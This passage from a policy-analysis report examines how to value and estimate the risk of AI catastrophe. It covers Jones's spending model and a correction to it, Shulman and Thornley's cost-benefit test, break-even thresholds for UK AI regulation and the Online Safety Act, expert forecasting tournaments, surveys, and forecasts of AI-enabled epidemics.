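Jones then ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random from the ranges in the table. The recommended spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP a year. It was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs and zero in 33 per cent. These percentages are shares of the combinations of assumptions tested, not the odds that spending is wise, and they would change if Jones had chosen other ranges.

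#### When the right amount is zero

According to Jones, the right amount to spend is zero if the product of three quantities is below 1: the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove, the number of years, and the value of removing all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP.

The last factor depends on the value of a life when the danger arrives. A typical American aged 40 has about 40 years left but will have only 30 by then, so Jones lowers the value of that life to $7.5 million. After discounting, this equals about 120 years of consumption. Half of 1 per cent of 120 is 0.6. The baseline product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3, well above 1. It drops below 1 if spending is a fifth as effective, if only a tenth of the risk is removable, or if the risk is 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

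#### A check on the model

A simpler calculation with the same inputs is much less favourable to spending. At the baseline, spending one year's GDP costs about $85,000 a person and lowers the risk of death from 1 to 0.75 per cent. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $25,000, less than a third of its cost. Early dollars reduce risk more than later ones, but even the first yields only about 40 cents in benefits. Yet the model's recommended spending is more than a year and a half of GDP.

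The gap arises because the equations include the risk reduction from all ten years of spending but only one year of the consumption that people give up. Counting the lost consumption in every year removes the factor of 10 from Jones's condition, so the baseline product falls from 3 to 0.3 and optimal spending becomes zero.

With this correction and the other baseline values, spending is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 2.4 per cent. The recommendation of 15.8 per cent of GDP then applies to a risk of 10 per cent, not 1 per cent. Well under half of the 10 million runs would favour any spending, because Jones did not try risks above 2 per cent. Some forecasts of extinction from AI, which a later section examines, are above 2.4 per cent, so the correction does not refute the case for spending, but it makes that case depend on a higher risk or more effective spending. The abstract of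 Jones's published chapter repeats the original conclusion, and anyone who cites the figure of 1 per cent of GDP should redo the calculation first.

Jones's second argument is a comparison with Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP when faced with a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large. But Jones grants that there is little reason to think 4 per cent was the right amount. People who stayed at home in 2020 also knew fairly well how that reduced their risk, while nobody knows how spending on AI safety would reduce the risk from AI.

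### One government's calculation

Shulman and Thornley ask whether a list of specific measures would pass an ordinary American cost-benefit test, without modeling the whole economy. The measures address nuclear war, pandemics and AI, and include vaccines for the most dangerous virus families, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms control, and AI safety research. Shulman and Thornley project that the whole list would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and assume that it would cut the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

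The benefit follows in four steps.

1. A catastrophe that kills 5 billion of 9 billion people would kill each American with a probability of at least 5 in 9. Cutting its chance by 0.1 points therefore cuts each American's risk of death by 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that prevents 181,500 expected deaths.
3. At $7 million per death, the lowest figure that the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
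4. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years, a discount rate of 7 per cent reduces it to $646 billion.

The benefit is about 1.6 times the cost, even with cautious choices at each step. It would be more than 20 times the cost if the risk fell by 0.5 points, each death were valued at $11.8 million and the discount rate were 3 per cent.

The most important assumption is that the measures would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and no data support it. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds like ours and judge whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in 1 out of every 1,000. They call this a low bar, and it may be. But if the measures prevented a catastrophe in only 1 world in 2,000, the benefit would fall to $323 billion, which is less than the cost.

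Their assumption is also far more optimistic than Jones's. At Jones's baseline, removing 0.1 points of risk would take about $8 trillion even if all of it were as effective as the most effective early spending, some 20 times what they assume. The two calculations concern different dangers, so they need not agree, but the gap between their assumptions affects the verdict more than any dispute over the value of a life. Frontier Economics could not find a figure for the same quantity, the effect of a measure, when it looked at British AI regulation.

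AI is also a small part of the total. The itemised costs come to about $320 billion, of which roughly $300 billion is for pandemics and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. The result therefore supports the package as a whole but does not show whether any particular AI rule is worth having.

#### The same sum in a smaller, poorer country

A government elsewhere that copied this calculation would usually reject the same measures, because its country would receive only a small part of the benefit even though the danger is the same. In a country of 20 million people that values a statistical life at $1 million, for example, the 0.1-point cut prevents 11,000 expected deaths, worth $11 billion, or $5.6 billion after discounting. The measures still cost $400 billion.

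The country loses by paying its fair share if nobody else pays. If it contributes $4 billion, a hundredth of the cost, and this buys a hundredth of the risk reduction, its citizens gain $56 million. If the $4 billion is part of an agreement under which others pay the rest, the country gets the full $5.6 billion of benefit. Shulman and Thornley make a similar point about a $1 trillion measure that would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a coalition. An analyst in a smaller country should therefore compare the cost of joining an agreement with the benefit of the whole agreement, but only if the others would drop out without the country's contribution.

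### Choices that change the value

The next table shows Shulman and Thornley's $646 billion recalculated with one choice changed at a time, except in the last row, which gives the figure for the smaller country. The cost stays at $400 billion.

| Choice | Value of the risk reduction | Covers the cost? |
|---|---|---|
| Original calculation | $646 billion | Yes |
| Discount rate of 2% | $1.04 trillion | Yes |
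| Benefit arrives in 50 years, at 7% | $43 billion | No |
| Benefit arrives in 50 years, at 2% | $472 billion | Yes |
| Only Americans alive today | $517 billion | Yes |
| Each death counts three times, to allow for future people | $1.94 trillion | Yes |
| Lives in every country, at $7 million each | $17.6 trillion | Yes |
| Country of 20 million, at $1 million per life | $5.6 billion | No |

If the benefit arrives within ten years, the measures pass at a discount rate of 7 per cent as well as at 2 per cent, but if it arrives in 50 years, whether they pass depends on the rate. The forecast date therefore deserves as much scrutiny as the discount rate.

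**Foreign lives.** The American deaths in the original calculation are less than 4 per cent of those the measures would be expected to prevent worldwide. Under the 2003 circular, agencies should concentrate on effects on US citizens and residents and report effects abroad separately. Agencies have departed from this before, as when the Biden administration included damage to other countries in its price for carbon.

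An analyst who counts foreign lives still has to consider what value to give each one. The value of a statistical life reflects what people can afford to pay, so a figure based on each country's own income would value a death in Malawi at a small fraction of a death in Norway. A single figure for all countries avoids that result but no longer measures what people would pay. An analyst can count foreign deaths without putting a price on them by reporting their number next to a domestic total in money. Readers can then apply whatever value they think right.

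**Extinction and future generations.** If an analysis adds up losses among people now alive, the death of all 9 billion is only 1.8 times as bad as the death of 5 billion. Many people would say the difference is much greater, because survivors could rebuild and have children. Whether to count people who would never be born is a moral question, which analysts can't answer by surveying wages or safety purchases.

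Jones tries counting one future generation as large as the present one. A newborn has about twice as many years ahead as a 40-year-old, so that generation adds twice the value of the people now living and triples the loss. Some philosophers go much further and count every person who might ever live. That could be trillions of people, and the loss would then outweigh everything else in the analysis, much as the unlimited losses did in Weitzman's dismal theorem.

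Shulman and Thornley reject that approach as a basis for government policy, although they are sympathetic to concern for the far future. It depends on a premise many people do not accept. It would also justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, such as cutting pensions and medical care to pay for self-sufficient underground colonies. Voters would remove a government that tried this. Shulman and Thornley would instead have governments fund every measure that passes the ordinary test, and fund protection for future people, such as refuges, to the extent that living people are willing to pay for it.

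Analysts should present the value to people now alive first, as in Shulman and Thornley's $517 billion estimate, and show any allowance for future generations on a separate line. If the first figure alone justifies a measure, officials who disagree about how to value future generations can still agree to adopt it. If the measure passes only when future generations are counted, the minister should know that the decision rests on a moral judgement about people who do not yet exist.

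## Calculating how much risk reduction would justify the cost

Even after putting a value on an AI catastrophe, an analyst needs its probability to include the loss in the total, and specialists disagree about that probability. In a break-even analysis, the analyst instead calculates how much a policy would have to reduce the probability to cover its cost. Readers can then judge whether a reduction of that size is believable.

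A policy breaks even when the probability it removes, multiplied by the loss, equals its cost. Rearranging this gives the formula:

required cut in probability = net cost of the policy ÷ loss if the event happens

A rule's net cost is its cost minus any benefits that already have a money value. If the net cost is £100 million and the disaster would cost £10 billion, the rule has to lower the chance of disaster by 1 percentage point to break even, for instance from 3 to 2 per cent. The cost and the probability have to cover the same period.

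The UK government's 2026 Green Book suggests a version of this calculation for benefits that have no price. Analysts work out how much the benefit would have to be worth for the net present value to rise above zero, then explain whether that is likely "based on past evidence". There is little past evidence on AI catastrophes, so judging that likelihood is the hardest step.

### The British options

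Option 3 in the UK's 2023 assessment, a new AI regulator with binding requirements, has a net cost of £7,510 million over ten years. If preventing a death is valued at £2 million, the regulator would have to prevent 3,755 expected deaths to break even. The table shows how much it would have to reduce the probability of events of different sizes, in percentage points over the decade. It also compares option 3 with option 2, the department's preferred choice, which costs £7,159 million less.

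| Deaths in Britain | Loss | Option 3 against doing nothing | Option 3 against option 2 | Option 2 against doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | £2bn | Impossible | Impossible | 18 |
| 10,000 | £20bn | 38 | 36 | 1.8 |
| 100,000 | £200bn | 3.8 | 3.6 | 0.18 |
| 1 million | £2tn | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.018 |

Preventing a single disaster could justify option 3 only if the disaster would kill at least 3,755 people in Britain, even if it were otherwise certain to happen. For a disaster that would kill 10,000, option 3 would be justified only if the chance of it happening within ten years were otherwise at least 38 per cent, which few people believe. For one that would kill a million, the threshold is low enough for informed people to disagree about whether the risk reaches it.

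The calculation counts only UK deaths because the Green Book measures value to UK residents. If a disaster killed a million people worldwide, in proportion to population, about 8,000 of them would be in the UK, and option 3 would need to cut the risk by about 45 points. An analyst who combines a global death toll with a national cost estimate could understate the required cut more than a hundredfold.

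Comparing option 3 only with doing nothing can also mislead. Suppose option 3 would cut the chance of a million deaths by 0.4 percentage points and option 2 would cut it by 0.1. Option 3 is better than doing nothing, with a net benefit of about £0.5 billion. But option 2 has a larger net benefit, about £1.6 billion, because option 3's extra 0.3-point reduction is less than the 0.36 points needed to justify its extra cost.

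#### The value of a death and other simplifications

The £2 million is a round figure. The UK government valued preventing a death on the roads at £1,703,822 in 2012 prices, and it raises that value as prices and incomes grow. Incomes per person have risen by roughly half in cash terms since then, so the value today is probably around £2.5 million (the Department for Transport publishes the exact figure in its TAG data book). At £2.5 million, option 3 would need to cut the risk by 30 percentage points for a catastrophe that kills 10,000 people, 3.0 points for 100,000 and 0.30 for a million. Compared with option 2, it would need cuts of 29, 2.9 and 0.29 points. But the assessment's costs are in 2019 prices, so £2 million is the better match, and using today's value would make the rule look better than it is.

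The table also discounts the costs but counts the deaths as if they happened at once. If the disaster would come in the tenth year, discounting the loss at 3.5 per cent raises the required cut for a million deaths from 0.38 to 0.53 points. The UK government's *Findings and Recommendations Green Book Discount Rate Review* gives a lower rate of 1.5 per cent for health effects, which would make the required cut 0.44 points. TRL's *Cost and benefit analysis of new vehicle safety technologies* (2024) applies 1.5 per cent only to the part of casualty values that reflects what people would pay for safety, and 3.5 per cent to everything else. The Treasury revised its main schedule of rates in October 2026, according to the manual for the software package *HM Treasury Green Book Cost-Benefit Analysis Primitives*, so a new assessment should use the revised rates.

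Counting other omitted benefits would lower the threshold. A disaster would also injure people and damage the economy, and if those losses were worth as much as the lives lost, the required cut in risk would halve. Option 3 might also reduce everyday harms such as discrimination, which would offset part of its cost. Counting the unpriced costs to consumers would raise the threshold. Across the range of costs in the sensitivity tests by the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, the required cut in risk for a disaster that kills a million people runs from 0.22 to 1.1 percentage points.

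### Break-even analysis in American security rules

Officials who write counterterrorism rules have the same problem as AI policy analysts, because attacks are rare and attackers adapt. The National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018) reports that the Department of Homeland Security has used break-even analysis for much of its recent work on major counterterrorism rules.

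One early case was a rule on the documents that travellers must show at US land borders. RAND judged that the available data and methods could not support a full cost-benefit analysis, so it used a model of terrorism risk to estimate how much the rule would have to reduce that risk to justify its cost. With expected losses from terrorism of $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year, depending on the value given to casualties, the rule had to reduce losses by 7 to 13 per cent, which implies a cost of roughly $360 million a year. If the true risk was half as large, the required reduction doubled to between 14 and 26 per cent, and if it was twice as large, the reduction fell to between 3.5 and 6.6 per cent.

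This version of the method still needs a probability, because an expected yearly loss already includes an estimate of how often attacks happen. If that estimate changes, so does the risk reduction needed to justify the cost. The table for Britain avoids this by covering each event separately, but readers have to supply the baseline risk.

The Transportation Security Administration used four attack scenarios in a break-even analysis to calculate how effective a proposed aircraft security rule would need to be to justify its cost. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University that is often critical of regulation, scored the analysis 4 out of 5 for its treatment of uncertainty but 0 for evidence that the rule would work. It gave the 0 because the agency described earlier aircraft rules without showing that they had achieved anything, which left readers unable to judge how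 effective the new rule would be.

Break-even analysis can also count against a policy. An article in Slate asked how many attacks the whole increase in American domestic security spending after 2001 would have to stop to justify its cost. The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart, who used this method in 2011, put the answer at 1,667 attacks a year on the scale of the failed Times Square car bomb, or more than four a day. Most readers can judge that number without training in statistics. However, it depends on the size of attack chosen, and would be much smaller for attacks as costly as September 11.

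### The Online Safety Act

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires websites and apps to protect users from illegal content and to protect children from some legal content. Officials could not estimate how much harm it would prevent, so they estimated the total cost of certain online harms and calculated the percentage the law would have to remove to justify its cost. They did this three times as the legislation developed.

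| Version | Yearly benefit needed | Online harm counted, per year | Required cut in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft Bill | £201m | About £6.5bn | 3.1% |
| Final-stage assessment, 2022 | £278m | £13.5bn | 2.1% |
| Enactment assessment, 2024 | £345m | £25.4bn | 1.3% |

The harm in the first row follows from the two figures in the UK government's draft assessment, *The Online Safety Bill*. Between the first and last versions, the law's cost rose by about 70 per cent, but the reduction in harm needed to justify it fell by more than half because the estimate of harm roughly quadrupled.

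Most of the latest change came from cyberstalking, which the Home Office found to be much more common than it had previously estimated. This was the main reason it raised its estimate of the social cost from £135 billion to £254 billion over ten years, according to *The Online Safety Act 2023* (2024) by the Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC), which reviews departments' impact assessments. Under the old estimate, harm would have had to fall by about 2.4 per cent to justify the 2024 costs. The new estimate may well be better, but it is not evidence of whether the Act reduces cyberstalking.

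The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *The Online Safety Act* (2024) gives a central threshold of 1.3 per cent, with a range of 0.9 to 1.7. It calls the approach "very conservative" because it counts only seven harms, including child sexual abuse, modern slavery, fraud and cyberbullying. That description is fair for the harms, but the department also left out several costs, such as effects on innovation, competition, privacy and freedom of expression, so the true threshold could be higher or lower.

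The department also published benefit-cost ratios of 2.3 if the Act reduced harm by 3 per cent and 3.8 if it reduced harm by 5 per cent. These ratios are the assumed reductions divided by 1.3, so they add no information about the Act. A reader who remembers the 3.8 but forgets the assumption would think that officials had measured a benefit. The UK government's web page *Potential impact of the Online Safety Bill* (2024) says that the Act must prevent "just 1.3%" of online harms. The word "just" implies that a reduction of this size is plausible, but the calculation does not show whether it is.

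The RPC rated the assessment "fit for purpose", but that rating covers only the estimate of direct business costs and the analysis of effects on small firms. It rated the cost-benefit analysis "satisfactory" and made two criticisms that apply equally to AI rules. One was that the break-even calculation relied too much on existing criminal offences. The RPC did not explain this criticism, but police and courts already act against fraud and stalking, so they would be responsible for some of any fall in those crimes.

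The other criticism concerned a narrower version of the law that officials had considered earlier, which cost about 20 per cent less. The RPC wanted to know why the wider version's extra benefit would justify its extra cost. If the 20 per cent gap still held, the wider version would have to prevent roughly an additional 0.26 per cent of the harm. Like the comparison between options 2 and 3, this calculation addresses the choice that ministers actually faced.

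### Where the method fails, and what helps

An analyst can get almost any threshold by changing the size of the assumed disaster. Option 3 looks impossible to justify if the disaster kills 10,000 people and arguable if it kills a million, and the formula gives no reason to prefer either figure. Showing several sizes of loss, as suggested earlier, guards against this only if the analyst fixes the sizes before calculating the thresholds. The analyst should also point out that as the assumed loss grows, the risk reduction needed to justify the cost shrinks, but so does the reduction the policy could plausibly achieve, because larger disasters are probably less likely.

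**Very large losses.** If everyone in Britain died, the loss at £2 million each would be about £136 trillion, and option 3 would need to cut the chance of that by only 1 in 18,000. If the analyst also counts a trillion future people, the threshold falls to about 1 in 270 million. Nobody can tell a cut that small from no cut, so the test can no longer reject anything. A rule a hundred times as expensive as option 3 would pass with a cut of 1 in 2.7 million. The table can include rows like these, but passing only in the last row gives a policy little support.

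**Judging whether the cut is plausible.** A required cut of 0.38 points combines two unknowns, how likely the disaster is and what share of that likelihood the rule would remove. They are easier to judge separately, and you can break the second down further by describing how the rule would work. The Mercatus Center's *A Framework for Evaluating Counterterrorism Regulations* similarly calls for security agencies to state their intended outcomes in terms of risk reduction before they choose a rule.

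Suppose a rule requires developers to test whether their models can help with biological weapons. Suppose also that half of all AI-assisted attacks would depend on a model the rule covers, that testing and repair would block the help in 60 per cent of those cases, and that half of the blocked attackers would find another route. The rule would then remove 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 15 per cent, of the risk. To cut the risk by 0.38 percentage points, the risk without the rule would have to be about 2.5 per cent over ten years. These percentages are invented, but specialists in testing or biosecurity can debate each of them, which they can't do with the 0.38 alone.

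Some of the cost in this calculation also has little to do with preventing the disaster. In the department's worked example for 2023, option 3 costs £561.6 million in compliance, of which £512.8 million falls on firms that use AI and £48.8 million on firms that sell it. Paperwork at a company that uses recruitment software seems unlikely to prevent mass deaths. If the sellers' share of the cost stayed the same for ten years, their part of the rule would cost about £580 million. To justify that cost, it would need to cut the probability of a disaster that kills a million people by 0.03 percentage points instead of 0.38. Effective safety testing might cost those firms far more than the assessment assumed, but the threshold for a targeted rule would probably still be much lower.

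Assessing each policy alone can credit it with too much of the risk reduction. Suppose the chance of a disaster that kills a million people is 1 per cent over the decade, and each of three policies must cut that risk by 0.4 percentage points to justify its cost. Each cut looks plausible alone, but together they total 1.2 points, which is more than the entire risk. Developers' own precautions and foreign laws would also remove some of the risk, and a British rule may have no effect on a model built and misused abroad. An analyst should list the other measures aimed at the same danger, test the package as a whole, and then estimate what each measure adds to the rest.

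Option 3's £56.7 million benefit from consumer trust would have to be 133 times as large to cover the costs alone. Trust would have to rise by nearly 11 points on a five-point scale, rather than the predicted 0.08. The case for option 3 therefore has to rest on the harm it prevents.

Forecasts of growth need the same treatment. Suppose option 3 would cut the chance of a million deaths by one percentage point. That cut would be worth £20 billion, which is £12.5 billion more than the rule costs. If the government's £47 billion a year is read in the way that fits its other figures, AI would add about £2.6 trillion to British output over the decade. Losing 0.5 per cent of that would cancel the rule's net benefit, so a supporter of the rule has to explain why it would not slow adoption enough to cause that loss.

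Supporters of AI spending face the same question. A £1 billion computing subsidy would break even if it caused 0.04 per cent of the £2.6 trillion, ignoring discounting and the cost of the investment behind the extra output. That sounds even easier than preventing 1.3 per cent of online harm, but it is equally weak evidence until someone explains how the subsidy would cause growth that private investors would not have produced without it.

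## Whether and how to estimate the probability

A break-even threshold helps only readers who have some idea of how large the risk is. Researchers have tried to estimate the risk of AI catastrophe by surveying specialists, running forecasting tournaments and modelling attacks step by step. Different groups put the chance that AI ends humanity or its prospects by 2100 at from about 0.1 to 20 per cent. Some critics conclude that governments should not use such figures.

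### The case against a number

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) object to governments relying on extinction forecasts, though not to their use in academic work or private decisions. They argue that a government that limits people's freedom, for instance by stopping developers from publishing models that anyone can download, owes an explanation to those who lose out. A probability does not provide that explanation unless forecasters can show how they arrived at it, and Narayanan and Kapoor find only three ways to do so.

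One way to estimate a probability is to count past cases. A car insurer looks at earlier accidents among similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. Choosing a different class might change the estimate by 20 per cent, which insurers can tolerate. For extinction caused by AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. None of these bears on whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

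Analysts can also calculate the probability of a catastrophe from a theory. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small asteroid impacts and can model how frequency falls as size grows, so they can estimate the chance of an impact larger than any on record. AI risk depends on technical progress and politics, and nobody has a comparable model of those.

That leaves personal judgement, which a forecaster can defend by pointing to a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a record cannot show skill at this kind of question. In their thought experiment, two forecasters predict many events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, and both know every true probability. The first always reports it. The second does too, but never goes below 1 per cent, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. The first is plainly better, but it would take on the order of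 a hundred million forecasts to be 95 per cent sure of seeing this in their logarithmic scores, which depend on the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. Under the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, it would take about a trillion.

The numbers are so large because the two forecasters differ on only one event in a hundred, and by less than a percentage point. Luck on the other 99 events far outweighs that difference. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from this that nobody can detect a forecaster's habit of overestimating rare disasters.

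The result is less general than it looks. The forecasters in the example predict different events, so much of the gap in their scores comes from which events each happened to get. If both predicted the same events, the same arithmetic would give about 100,000 forecasts under the logarithmic score. A tester who looked only at rare events would need even fewer. If a forecaster gives 300 events a 1 per cent chance each and is right, about three should happen, and there is only a 5 per cent chance that none will. If the true chances were one in a million, almost certainly none would happen, and the overestimate would show after 300 questions. But no tester can check whether skill at judging other rare events carries over to extinction by AI, so the argument about reference classes still holds on that point.

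Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the published figures to be too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives zero to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster does best to report a figure from the upper part of the range. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasters may also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but leave those aside because they think people who want to restrict others carry the burden of proof.

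### Four months of argument

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which they consider the best exercise of its kind. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were specialists in the risks, and the others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Participants made forecasts, explained their reasons, and tried to persuade one another. Because no one could be rewarded for correctly forecasting extinction, the institute paid bonuses for persuasive arguments and for accurately predicting what other participants would say.

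| Chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that "few minds were changed", even among the most active participants. The journal version, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), likewise reports that neither side materially changed the other's views. The institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and asked them to look for questions that would settle the matter by 2030. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 per cent.

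Differences in who took part may explain some of the gap. About 42 per cent of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Half of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have cared more about the subject. The experts' median is therefore a poor guide to what AI specialists in general believe, though this does not show that it is wrong.

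### What defenders of estimates reply

The oldest reply is that a decision made without a stated probability still relies on an implicit estimate. According to the British table of break-even thresholds, a minister who rejects option 3 on cost grounds, with a disaster of a million deaths in mind, is acting as if the new regulator would cut the chance of that disaster by less than 0.38 percentage points over ten years. That implicit estimate may be correct.

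Narayanan and Kapoor rely on beliefs of this kind themselves. They write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, which is a claim about how a policy changes a probability. When Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called a 15 per cent chance of doom optimistic, they answered that the figure was about a thousand times too high to be called that, which puts their own threshold for optimism near 0.015 per cent. One reader commented under the essay that if the forecasts are worthless, they also cannot support confidence that restrictions are unnecessary.

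The strongest argument for making policy without estimating the probability rests on the burden of proof. A court can acquit without estimating the chance that the defendant is innocent, and a liberal state can likewise refuse to coerce people on contested evidence. This principle applies much more strongly to a ban on publishing models than to research spending or a duty to report accidents, which restrict hardly anyone. It also has a downside, which grows with the true size of the risk.

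Defenders add that a range can be useful even when nobody trusts its middle. Every group median in the tournament and its follow-up is above 0.1 per cent. A measure that is justified at a 0.1 per cent risk would therefore be justified under all of them, while one that needs a 30 per cent risk would be justified under none. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that even the superforecasters may have vastly overestimated the risk, so the lower bound is unreliable. But they too recommend policies that make sense across a range of possible risks and do some good even if the risk is negligible, and identifying such policies requires considering what the range is. The range does not settle many other choices. For example, with the correction described earlier, Jones's model favours heavy spending on AI safety only if the risk is above about 2.4 per cent, which is between the superforecasters' median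 and the AI experts'.

The remaining reply is that people can forecast narrower events better, and Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. They accept forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, because the outcomes eventually become known and bad forecasters can be identified. Some of those outcomes are now known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Domain experts had given that outcome an 8.6 per cent chance and superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent.

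These results complicate the claim that forecasters exaggerate. Forecasters underestimated the speed of AI progress, and the group with the lower estimates of extinction risk underestimated it more. Beliefs about speed and risk are connected. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction risk when told to assume that very powerful AI would exist by 2070. They had given a 1 per cent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. But accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with views of long-run risk, so it does not support the more worried forecasters either. Individual forecasters also did no better than a simple rule predicting no change.

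By 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute had stopped asking for a single probability and was asking for separate ones under slow and rapid AI progress. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of a panel in May and June 2026. In the slow scenario AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid scenario it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The table shows the median expert's probability of a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years.

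| Catastrophe by | Slow progress to 2030 | Rapid progress to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Splitting the question this way helps an analyst because some of the disagreement about catastrophic risk is about how capable AI will become. It also makes it easier to follow the rule from the discussion of benefit figures, that estimates of growth and danger should assume the same AI. The risk estimates that match a growth forecast from the rapid-progress scenario are in the right-hand column.

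The same panel considered an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave it a 62 per cent chance of happening by 2050 and the median superforecaster 70 per cent. Experts and superforecasters had disagreed eightfold about extinction in 2022, but their estimates were close here. Agreement is easier when both groups think an event more likely than not, and it does not make them right, but this forecast can be checked within the lifetimes of some of the forecasters.

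### Surveys

Surveys are the cheapest way to collect probabilities, and their figures are the ones quoted most often. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that 1,321 people answered. The median was 5 per cent, the mean was 16.2 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 per cent. Opposing sides can each accurately quote whichever average suits them, but neither average shows how widely the respondents disagreed.

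A survey figure has other weaknesses. Researchers interested in the topic may be more likely to reply. The question sets no date, so one respondent may have thought of the next thirty years and another of the next thousand. The answer format can also affect estimates. When the organisers of the 2022 tournament also questioned members of the public, those who answered in odds gave estimates about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages, apparently because people who see percentages look for an answer between 1 and 99. Specialists have more settled views and may be less easily swayed, but a staff member of the institute said the size of the effect had surprised the team.

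The counterfactual is the worst problem for policy analysis. Astronomers can state the chance of an asteroid strike if nobody intervenes. AI has no clear "no precautions" case, because developers work on keeping systems controllable as part of making a product that people will buy. A survey respondent who puts the risk at 5 per cent has presumably allowed for some future safety rules and some effort by companies, but we can't tell how much from the survey. Subtracting a policy's effect from that number may therefore count the policy twice.

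Chatbots are a newer source of false agreement. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of them answered between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, a far narrower spread than the researchers'. The estimate rose with the model's price, from 7 per cent for a typical cheap model to 13 per cent for an expensive one. Nearly a fifth of the explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models probably echo published polls. An official who cites a chatbot's estimate in support of a poll may therefore be citing the same poll twice.

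### Forecasts of an AI-enabled epidemic

A panel can do more than a survey if the organisers define the event tightly, ask how the estimate changes under stated conditions, and include the policies under consideration among those conditions. The Forecasting Research Institute did all three in its 2025 study of biological risk, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic, by accident or on purpose, that killed more than 100,000 in 2028.

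| Condition | Median expert's estimate for the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row are measures to keep users from tricking a model into giving dangerous help, and a legal duty for firms that make synthetic genetic material to check customers and orders. The last two rows differ by 0.85 percentage points a year, which is the kind of figure that Frontier Economics could not find. It comes from judgement, but readers can use it directly in a cost-benefit calculation. At exactly 100,000 deaths per epidemic, the safeguards would prevent 850 expected deaths a year, worth $8.5 billion at $10 million each.

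That death toll is a minimum, since the question also covers every larger epidemic. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models a case in which AI helps more science graduates make pathogens and plan attacks. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent, also a change of 0.85 percentage points. But the expected toll is 12,000 extra deaths a year, because the average epidemic in the calculation kills about 1.4 million people. Two analysts who agree on the change in probability could therefore still differ fourteenfold in their estimates of the benefit.

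Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that one existing model had already done so when the team tested it. With that condition met, a literal reading of the table would put the risk at 1.5 per cent a year.

A randomised trial by Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, suggested otherwise. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use language models from the summer of 2025, some with biological safeguards removed. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compared the outcome with forecasts from 77 people.

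| Share of novices who completed all three core tasks | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 12% | 6.6% |
| Internet and language models | 27% | 5.2% |

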